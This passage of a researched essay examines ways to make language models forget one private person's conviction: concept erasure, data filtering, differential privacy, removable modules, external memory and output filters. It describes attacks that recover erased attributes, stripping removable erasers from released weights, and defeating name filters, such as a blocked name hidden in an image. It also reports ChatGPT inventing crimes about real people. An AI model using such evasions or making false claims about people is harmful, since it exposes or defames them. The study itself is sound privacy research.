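The group means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so d = (4, 0) and μ = (0, 0). The two numbers have variances of 5 and 1 and a covariance of 1, which gives dᵀΣ⁻¹ = (1, −1) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 4. The formula becomes r(x) = (x₂, x₂). Both groups now have a mean of (0, 0), and Marrendal's vector is identical to that of person C, who has no conviction. Setting the first number to zero would also make the means equal, but the mean squared change would be 5 instead of 4. LEACE changes the vectors less because the two numbers tend to rise together, so it can use the second to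 restore part of the first.

LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender from BERT's biography vectors, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than chance.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only to linear predictors, at the edited layer, on the data used to calculate the means. Outside those limits, an attacker may still recover the attribute.

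Suppose that, after an edit, convicted people have the values −3 and 3 and everyone else has −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so the best-fitting linear classifier gives everyone a 50% probability of having been convicted. But squaring the values gives 9 for convicted people and 1 for the others, which separates them perfectly. An attacker can also use a linear score by choosing the threshold by hand. Labelling everyone above 2 as convicted is right for three of the four values, which is possible because the theorem limits loss, not accuracy.

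*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps on four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. The score is the probability that an attacker ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. After LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, but LEACE guarantees that score by construction, so it shows almost nothing about what an attacker could learn. On new people, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

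An attribute can also stay readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender might be hidden across a whole dataset but recoverable among nurses. In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues found a medical example. They imagined a hospital that shares its X-ray vectors so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors scored 0.804 at detecting tubes. Knowing the diagnosis alone would give 0.886, because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so the vectors seemed to reveal nothing extra. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still scored 0.771. A variant of LEACE that equalizes the means within each diagnosis kept the vectors more useful for diagnosis, but lowered the attacker's score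 only to 0.767.

The restriction to one layer matters because later layers are non-linear and can turn traces that a linear classifier misses into ones it can detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits changed. They call this concept scrubbing. When they scrubbed parts of speech from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting any sentence depends on grammar, so scrubbing a diagnosis would probably raise the loss much less, but the researchers left tests of narrower concepts to future work.

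### Erasing against any predictor

Stopping every predictor requires making the edited vectors statistically independent of the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much other information the vectors can then keep. If A is the attribute and X the original vector, the edited vector can carry at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows A. In the example with four people, the four vectors are equally likely, so X carries 2 bits, and knowing whether the person is convicted leaves 1 bit. The edit kept that bit by giving each convicted person the same vector as an unconvicted one. The paper's method reaches the limit only when the groups' probability distributions match in this way, and it assumes a finite set of possible vectors whose probabilities are known.

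For real activations, the probabilities are unknown. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is infeasible to block all non-linear predictors of the attribute and leave the other information intact. In the worst case, the activations might hold the attribute in something like encrypted form.

Later methods try to get close in practice. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their means. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method that reduces a measure of non-linear dependence in many small steps. The paper also tests earlier methods against several kinds of non-linear classifier. Even the best of those methods left the attribute predictable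 at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into a new one, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from the new vector and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it but has to keep everything else. A penalty discourages any dependence between the new vector and gender.

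All three methods have been tested on BERT's biography vectors, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The figures for Obliviator and the encoder are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, strong setting | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, milder setting | 55.9% | 65.5% |
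| Obliviator | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, trained with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | 56% | 74% |

In 2025, LEOPARD lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points when it reduced gender accuracy to about 56%. In October 2026, the encoder and decoder lowered profession accuracy by only about 6 points at a similar gender accuracy. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender did less damage in newer, more capable language models, which seem to keep gender and profession more separate. The damage was worse when the data was skewed so that the attribute and the useful information were correlated.

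Proofs have not advanced as far. Simai and colleagues guarantee complete erasure only if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the new vectors are exactly independent of gender, and training may achieve neither. They also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of professions. The percentages in the table come from the attackers that researchers tried, so a stronger attacker might do better. *MUtE* (2026) calls general non-linear erasure an open challenge.

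### From a category to one person

These methods compare groups of people, but Marrendal wants a model to lose one fact about her. A developer could erase convictions as a category, but the edit would also apply to politicians whose crimes are public record, and the model would probably get worse at any text about courts.

The developer could instead treat whether a text is about Marrendal as the attribute, and give texts about her the same mean vector as all other texts. This would make her harder to recognise, so it would affect the model's knowledge of her job as much as that of her conviction.

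Using only texts about Marrendal and treating the conviction as the attribute would be more precise, but LEACE would then leave every vector unchanged. The real Marrendal is convicted in all of these texts, so there is no second mean to compare and the attribute has zero covariance with the activations. The developer could invent texts in which the court acquitted her, but the difference in means might then reflect the wording of those texts instead of what the weights store about her.

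Even if someone found the right direction for each person, the method would not scale well. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, one of the models Akbari and colleagues used, has 4,096 numbers in each vector. If every request removed one independent direction, 4,096 requests would make every vector at that layer identical. Small samples are another obstacle. The X-ray dataset used by He and colleagues had only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung, so they could estimate that group's direction only roughly. There would be far less data on a person whose conviction appears in one newspaper article.

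Concept erasure therefore seems much better suited to a rule such as "this model must not infer anyone's ethnicity" than to a request from one person. But erasure wouldn't stop the model from repeating a text that mentions someone's ethnicity, or a reader from working it out from other details.

### Merging the edit into the weights

An eraser usually runs as an extra step between two layers, so anyone who holds the weights can skip it and recover the original activations. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) therefore requires a lasting change to the weights. It targets named subjects such as Harry Potter, which is closer to Marrendal's request. However, it defines success as chance-level accuracy on a set of questions, which again measures ignorance by the model's answers.

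Defenders of concept erasure can reply that the developer can merge a linear edit into the weights. If the edit multiplies a representation x by a matrix P, and the next layer multiplies the result by W, then W(Px) = (WP)x. Ravfogel and colleagues use this identity to calculate the edited matrix W′ = WP. In the example with four people, weights of (2, 5) become (0, 7). The original weights gave 11 for Marrendal and 3 for person C, and the merged weights give 7 for both. If the developer deletes the old weights, nobody can work out from (0, 7) that they were (2, 5).

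However, the layers before the edit still produce (3, 1) for Marrendal, and someone with the weights can probe them. Scrubbing from the first layer onwards would make this harder, but only for linear probes. LEOPARD is also a matrix multiplication, so a developer could merge it in the same way, though the model would lose more of its usefulness. The best encoder in the table is a non-linear network that doesn't reduce to a single matrix, so it would have to remain a separate component, which anyone with the weights could remove.

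## The case that ignorance must be arranged before training

Unlearning and concept erasure both start with a model that has already learned about Marrendal's conviction. The developer then has to find whatever the weights hold about it and show that nothing is left. Supporters of prevention argue that developers should avoid this position. A model that never trained on the newspaper article is already the reference model that an unlearned model has to resemble. Nobody can recover from its weights what only the article could have taught it.

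Developers can remove personal data from the training text, limit how much a model learns from any one document, or keep facts in a separate part of the system that they can delete later. Each of these options takes work before anyone has asked for their data to be removed.

### Filtering the training text

The simplest filters are regular expressions, which match strings with a fixed form, such as email addresses. They are fast enough for very large datasets but work poorly on names, which have no fixed form. In a small test on résumés, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that regular expressions caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name that the testers had not listed in advance. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that also uses a model to recognise names, caught all the personal data.

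Presidio does worse on messier text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 159 names that Presidio had missed in tutoring transcripts a company had already cleaned. About 93% of the strings marked as phone numbers were not personal data. OpenAI's detection model, privacy-filter, found only 62.7% of the personal data in 100 synthetic examples, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026). *PIIBench* (2026) reports that rule-based tools fail on job titles in ordinary prose, which is how most pages would mention Marrendal's work.

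She wants the link between her name and a crime removed. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) tried to detect such links in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*. Japanese law gives special protection to criminal records, medical histories and several other categories of information, even when the information is already public. The researchers found names in 1.06 million of 2.61 million Japanese web pages. They then used language models to pick out 1,216 pages that seemed to connect an identifiable person with a protected category, and trained faster classifiers on 954 of them.

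In cross-validation on this dataset, the best classifier scored above 0.95 on every measure. It did much worse on the wider set of web pages. Two people checked samples of the pages it flagged and judged that 45% to 47% contained protected information about someone identifiable. Most of the others discussed illness, crime or disability without revealing anything protected about a particular person. Minamoto and colleagues explain that the name and the sensitive detail are often far apart in a text, and a classifier has to work out whether they belong together.

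Wrongly removing some pages may be acceptable, since pages with sensitive personal data seem to be a tiny share of the web. Missed pages are a bigger problem. The best classifier would need more than a month on eight graphics processors to check the full corpus of 184 million texts. A faster pair of classifiers found 91.1% of the sensitive pages in the dataset, but language models had identified those pages, so the figure excludes any they overlooked. People can't find all the missed pages by hand. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped dataset, covered only 0.1% of it, partly because the auditors had to check what the tools flagged.

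### Whether a filtered model stays ignorant

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that filtering lasts. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about a hazardous area of biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

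This test isn't the most relevant one for Marrendal, because anyone who has the article about her doesn't need a model to learn of her conviction. She has more reason to worry that ordinary further training, on text that never mentions her, could bring the fact back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this too, using Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the removed subject did not improve, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working.

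They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. A conviction reported in one article fits the first description. But a keyword list can find most documents about a scientific field because the field has its own vocabulary, while the article about Marrendal uses the same words as thousands of other court reports, and only her name sets it apart. A model also won't learn a whole field from a few missed documents, whereas a single missed document can contain all the facts of a conviction. If the filter catches every copy, the resistance to later training probably carries over to facts about people, but the experiment did not test this.

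### Limiting what one document can teach

Differential privacy doesn't require the developer to find the sensitive text. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each sequence of text in a batch, which is the direction in which that sequence would move the weights, and then averages the gradients. Differentially private training first shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise:

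update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC × z]

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient of sequence i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The vector z contains random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. If C is 1 and the article's gradient has length 5, clipping divides it by five. A pattern that thousands of sequences share still adds up and stands out from the noise, but a single sequence can contribute no more than C.

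*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start. Its guarantee has the same form as the definition of closeness to retraining, but compares training with and without one sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose models trained without the article name fraud as Marrendal's crime in 1% of runs. Adding one sequence about her conviction can raise this to at most 7.4%, since e² is about 7.4. The limit applies to the weights themselves, so it holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented.

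Google also tested whether the model had memorized text. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. It found no matches, even when it allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

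Differentially private training is meant to make a model lose some factual knowledge, but the model still makes claims where its knowledge has gaps. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with the same training mixture but about twice as many weights. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before those articles existed, did about as well as VaultGemma. The researchers found that private training spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones, so a model like this might invent a crime for Marrendal.

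### When several documents state the same fact

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, so a fact that appears in several gets less protection. Removing one sequence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k of them, one at a time, can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The table starts from the same 1% as before and leaves out δ, which also grows but makes no practical difference here.

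| Sequences that state the conviction | Total ε | Largest factor | Highest chance of naming fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 100% |

With ten records, the guarantee gives no protection, because it allows the model to name the crime every time, even if the model would otherwise have done so only once in 485 million runs.

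Even a single article can count as several records. Google sampled most documents fewer than three times but some as many as seven, and its guarantee applies to each copy separately. At seven copies, ε is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million. A developer could instead define a record as everything written about a person, but would then have to find all of it before training, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

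A model may learn far less than the guarantee allows. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared at different frequencies. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When ε was 13 or lower, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The model was small and there were only a few facts at each frequency, so the numbers may not apply to VaultGemma. VaultGemma answered one trivia question in nine, so it must have learned some widely repeated facts.

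Differential privacy therefore separates facts by how often they occur, regardless of how sensitive they are. This happens to work for Marrendal, whose employer appears on dozens of pages and whose conviction appears on one. It would do little to protect someone whose illness was mentioned in a hundred forum posts.

### Parts that a developer can remove

Another approach lets the model learn from sensitive data but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can delete. SISA does this by training a separate model on each shard. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines the parts more closely in a mixture of experts, where a router at each layer sends each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks, called experts. Each data owner freezes a copy of a shared public model and trains one new expert on their own data. All the experts learn to work with the same public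 model, so the developer can combine them without pooling the data.

Deleting an expert removes the influence of its owner's dataset. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks. The full model, with eight experts and 37 billion weights, averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

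If the local newspaper had trained its own expert, removing that expert would meet Marrendal's request exactly, as long as no other dataset repeated the story. The model would also lose everything else it had learned from that newspaper. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so nobody could make one for each person. The combined model can leak an expert's data until the developer removes that expert. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents and recovered 0.7% of them from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for owners of sensitive data.

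*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that achieves a similar separation in a single training run. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of the model's weights before training. Text that a classifier marks for removal updates only these weights. When the text is clearly safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text that the classifier cannot classify confidently updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

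Reserving weights for an unwanted subject helps with documents that a filter would miss. Once those weights have learned the subject, unmarked text about it mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. Restoring biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering. It took 13 million after RMU, which redirects activations in a finished model. Training with reserved weights was 6% less efficient.

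*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its topic out of the training data. The researchers tested up to 20 topics, in a small model trained on children's stories.

None of these experiments tried to isolate one person. The reserved weights can learn to recognise biology from thousands of articles, but a single article about Marrendal gives them very little to learn from. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) comes closer by giving each text its own selection of removable neurons to memorize it. The method depends on recognising repeated copies as the same text, and it worked less well when half of these identifications were inconsistent. Differently worded reports of a conviction would probably count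 as different texts. This is a serious weakness, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording is what enables a model to answer questions about a person.

### Keeping facts in a database

An external database gives the developer a row for each fact, which an ordinary language model lacks. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) use a language model to mark facts in the training text. For "Ilse Marrendal was convicted of fraud", the marked version would contain a query for her conviction, followed by the value "fraud". The database stores the value, and the training program leaves it out of the loss, so the model learns to write the query rather than predict the value. When someone uses the model, a program looks up each query in the database and inserts the answer.

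To make the system forget, the developer deletes the entry. On TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors, deletion passed the usual threshold for forgetting without reducing the model's usefulness. The design also made small models more accurate. In biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, 31.9% of the claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

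*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from Wikipedia to general web text, with about 2.2 billion database entries. Each entry links to its source document, so a developer could find every entry that came from the article about Marrendal. The largest model has only 360 million weights, but with the database it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions.

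*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) supports the claim that deletion works in the earlier design. Raeesi and Roed carried out 12,228 deletions, each covering a fact and its known aliases, and questioned the model with the database on and off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With it on, similar entries led the model back to the answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database, and in 13.6% with databases that the auditors had filled with misleading near-duplicates. A developer can at least see these entries and delete them too.

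The 0.11% may understate what the weights hold, because a model that has learned to rely on lookups could fail without them even if it holds the fact. Feldman and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they blocked lookups in their own models. On PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, a 360-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia fell from 46.5% to 13.5%. They interpret drops like this as evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights. But an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text scored 16.2%, so on this test the weights seem to hold almost as much knowledge as they would have after ordinary training. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, though, and the gap was much wider on a task that involved completing factual sentences, where the model with lookups blocked scored 27.4% and the ordinary model 46.3%.

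Facts can still get into the weights if the marking step misses them. The sentence "Marrendal, who once served time for fraud, now keeps the books at a haulage firm" mentions a conviction in passing. If the annotator marks only her job, the model trains on the conviction as usual. External memory therefore depends on detecting facts, as filtering does, though an annotator that marks facts of every kind doesn't have to decide which ones are sensitive.

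### Requests that arrive after training

The most obvious objection to prevention is that Marrendal made her request after the model had learned about her conviction. This applies most directly to filtering, because leaving the article out of the next model's training data doesn't change the current model. A filter for whole categories, such as convictions of private individuals, would have protected her without a request, if it had worked. Differential privacy also protects people who never ask, and a database lets the developer act on a request immediately.

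Distillation offers a way to retrain an ordinary model without tracking down every document that contains the unwanted fact. The method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in an existing model, then trains a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. The new model learns from those outputs, so it has no direct way to inherit knowledge that no longer appears in them. If some of the outputs still reveal the conviction, the new model can learn it.

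The experiments dealt with languages and arithmetic, not people. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 training steps. The new model also needed as many updates as the original pretraining, so the method loses the saving in computation that makes unlearning attractive. Distillation makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because the same run could handle all the requests the company has received.

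### Public figures and indirect mentions

A developer can't solve the detection problem by removing every page that names someone. This would discard about 41% of the pages in Minamoto and colleagues' sample, and the model would know nothing about politicians, scientists or historical figures. Replacing names with placeholders would keep the rest of the text, but the model would still know nothing about these people. The filter therefore has to decide whose information is private, and the answer can change. If Marrendal runs for parliament, voters may have a legitimate interest in her conviction. A developer with a database can add her conviction that day, whereas a filtered model would need more training.

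Filters also tend to miss facts that no page states. The charity's list of speakers, the court calendar with her initials and the gap in her CV contain nothing that a reasonable filter would remove. The legal guidelines that Minamoto and colleagues followed don't cover information that merely suggests a protected fact, so a classifier that applied them perfectly would leave all three pages in the training data.

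## The dispute over whether keeping a model silent is enough

When someone asks OpenAI to delete their personal data from an existing model, the company keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of the training data for later models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI doesn't try to remove the information from the existing model's weights. It told Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible because the influence of a single document spreads across billions of weights.

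Marrendal would therefore get a model that may still hold her conviction but doesn't mention it. Supporters of this approach think she needs nothing more. She worries that an employer, a landlord or a neighbour will find out, and none of them can find out from a model that never mentions it. Opponents reply that the company still has the fact and could reveal it later, by choice or by accident. The model might also treat her differently because of it.

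### How developers keep a model silent

A developer can fine-tune a model to decline certain questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when a search engine would show it. Developers can also use filters outside the model. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the model's answer. OpenAI's filters look for blocklisted terms, such as the names of people who have made a successful request.

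Blocking a name hides everything about the person, so Marrendal's job would disappear from ChatGPT's answers along with her conviction. OpenAI can now block a single detail, but it described this to the regulators as a measure for public figures. OpenAI also acts only if it can establish that the information belongs uniquely to the requester, for instance through an email address or phone number, and a newspaper report of a trial in 2004 would probably contain neither. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still concluded that OpenAI's measures together give people an adequate way to request deletion, on the understanding that the company keeps looking for better solutions.

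### Filters on the unlearning benchmarks

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple measures like these could match the unlearning methods of the time. They first told models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books. This instruction halved a 7-billion-weight model's score for familiarity with the books, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. GPT-4 with the same instruction scored better than all the fine-tuned models. But the instruction also reduced the smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

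On TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors, a similar instruction had no effect, so the researchers filtered the model's answers instead. The table shows the results when the filter had to hide 20 authors.

| Output filter | Questions about hidden authors that got no answer | Questions about other authors answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the authors' names | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer is about them | 92.2% | 99.5% |
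| LLaMA-2 7B, asked the same question | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 93% |

A plain search for names did about as well as GPT-4 and did not worsen answers about other people. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. They argue that this matters little in practice, because a user never sees the two models side by side. If the developer has already released the weights, neither a filter nor unlearning can remove the fact from the existing copies. If the developer has kept the weights private, users see only the outputs, which a filter can control as well as fine-tuning can.

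This is a good argument against benchmarks that measure only outputs. It is less convincing as a defence of filters, because the experiment included only ordinary questions and no attempts to get around the filter. Even on those questions, the name search let through 8% of the answers it should have stopped. It would also miss an exchange that leaves the name out. If a user asks whether the bookkeeper at Tarn & Holloway has a criminal record, the model can answer "Yes, for fraud" without mentioning Marrendal.

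### Hamburg's case that there is nothing to delete

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information defended silence on different grounds, arguing in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data.

Hamburg's authority bases its argument on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights make "ller" likely after "Mü" in some contexts and "he" likely in others, as in the German word *Mühe* (effort). Under EU law, information is personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which can each point to a particular person. The authority argues that a token such as "ller" points to nobody, and that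 the learned relationships between tokens reflect patterns in language rather than information about Mia Müller.

Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but the authority doubts that this changes the legal position. The court counts a person as identifiable only if someone could identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and an attacker needs the original training data to check whether an answer came from it or was made up and happens to be right. Attacks that overcome a developer's safeguards might also break German law.

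If this is correct, Marrendal has no right to erasure from the model itself, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. She can still demand erasure from the inputs and outputs of a chatbot that uses the model. The authority also advises organisations that run their own copy of the model to add filters against extracting details about people, although it doubts that the extracted details would count as personal data stored in the model.

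The argument about tokens seems weak, because parts that don't individually relate to a person can together yield a fact about her. No single letter in the newspaper article about Marrendal related to her either. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions about individual invented people, which general patterns in language can't explain. The argument about effort is stronger for a phone number that appears only after a long and exact prompt. But an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant isn't carrying out an attack, and Marrendal doesn't need the training data to recognise her own conviction.

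The Hamburg authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key would restore all of the training data. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position, accepting that a model contains the few personal details it has memorized and treating the prompt as the key to them. In its view, whether those details count as personal data depends on how likely someone is to use that prompt in a particular application. VISCHER's view fits Marrendal's situation better, since she is worried about one sentence, not the whole dataset.

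Other officials were also unconvinced. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports a mixed reception in the EU and dismay from a California legislator who had written a bill on personal information in AI models.

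### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it would begin to answer a question about him, then delete what it had written and show an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. All of them worked normally in OpenAI's interface for developers, so the filter blocked the names in ChatGPT without changing the underlying model.

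Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed corporate misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that the first block on a name may date from then. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using EU law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that the company responded by blocking his name.

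Other people on the list hadn't asked for their names to be blocked. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had made no request. Turley, also a law professor, had publicly objected when ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. He told The New York Times that it was chilling to be falsely named and then "effectively erased" (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block in early December.

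The block affected everyone called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. An engineer also showed that hiding the name in faint type in a picture of an equation could make ChatGPT stop without the user knowing why. A website could include a blocked name in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

One David Mayer, a theatre professor who died in 2023, had already suffered from this kind of matching. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that he had faced frozen payments and cancelled travel plans as a result. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was related to the block. The company now requires proof that the information belongs to one person, which should protect people who share a name with someone on the blocklist but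 may leave someone with a common name unprotected.

Name blocks also reveal that there is something to hide. After users found one blocked name, they searched for others, and reporters looked for the lawsuit or complaint behind each. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a criminal conviction. Half of them have their names blocked, as do 10 of the other 9,900 people for unrelated reasons. Then 50 of the 60 blocked people have a conviction. An employer who types in Marrendal's name and gets an error message can raise their estimate that she has a conviction from 1% to 83%, even though the model has output no facts about her.

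A refusal that applies to everyone avoids this problem. If ChatGPT declined all questions about the criminal records of private individuals, an employer would learn nothing from its refusal to discuss Marrendal's. This is a good reason to train models to refuse whole categories of information rather than questions about listed names. The approach works only if the model refuses just as consistently when it has no information to withhold.

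### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb, co-founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has challenged OpenAI's reliance on blocking. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. datenschutz notizen reports that when Schrems asked for the data OpenAI held on him, he received only his account information, so he couldn't find out where the wrong date came from. The case moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending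 in December 2025.

noyb's next complaint (noyb, 2025) went to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, but the answer included details that resembled his real life. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. Ireland's authority took the lead on the case in June 2025, and it was still pending in late November 2026.

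Both complaints rely on the rule that personal data must be accurate. In comments republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may be untrue. ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. If so, the same model might still produce the story with search switched off.

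These cases show why silence doesn't satisfy someone who wants a correction, but they offer less support for the claim that holding a fact is harmful in itself. The weights may never have stored the claim that Holmen committed murder, because a model can make up details about a person it knows little about. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Marrendal's conviction is real, so the accuracy rule wouldn't obviously help her, and she needs an argument against holding true information.

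### Control, use and possession

The two sides have little to disagree about once a developer has released the weights, because anyone can run a copy without the filters. The Hamburg authority advises each organisation that runs a copy to add its own filters, which would leave Marrendal dependent on the least careful organisation.

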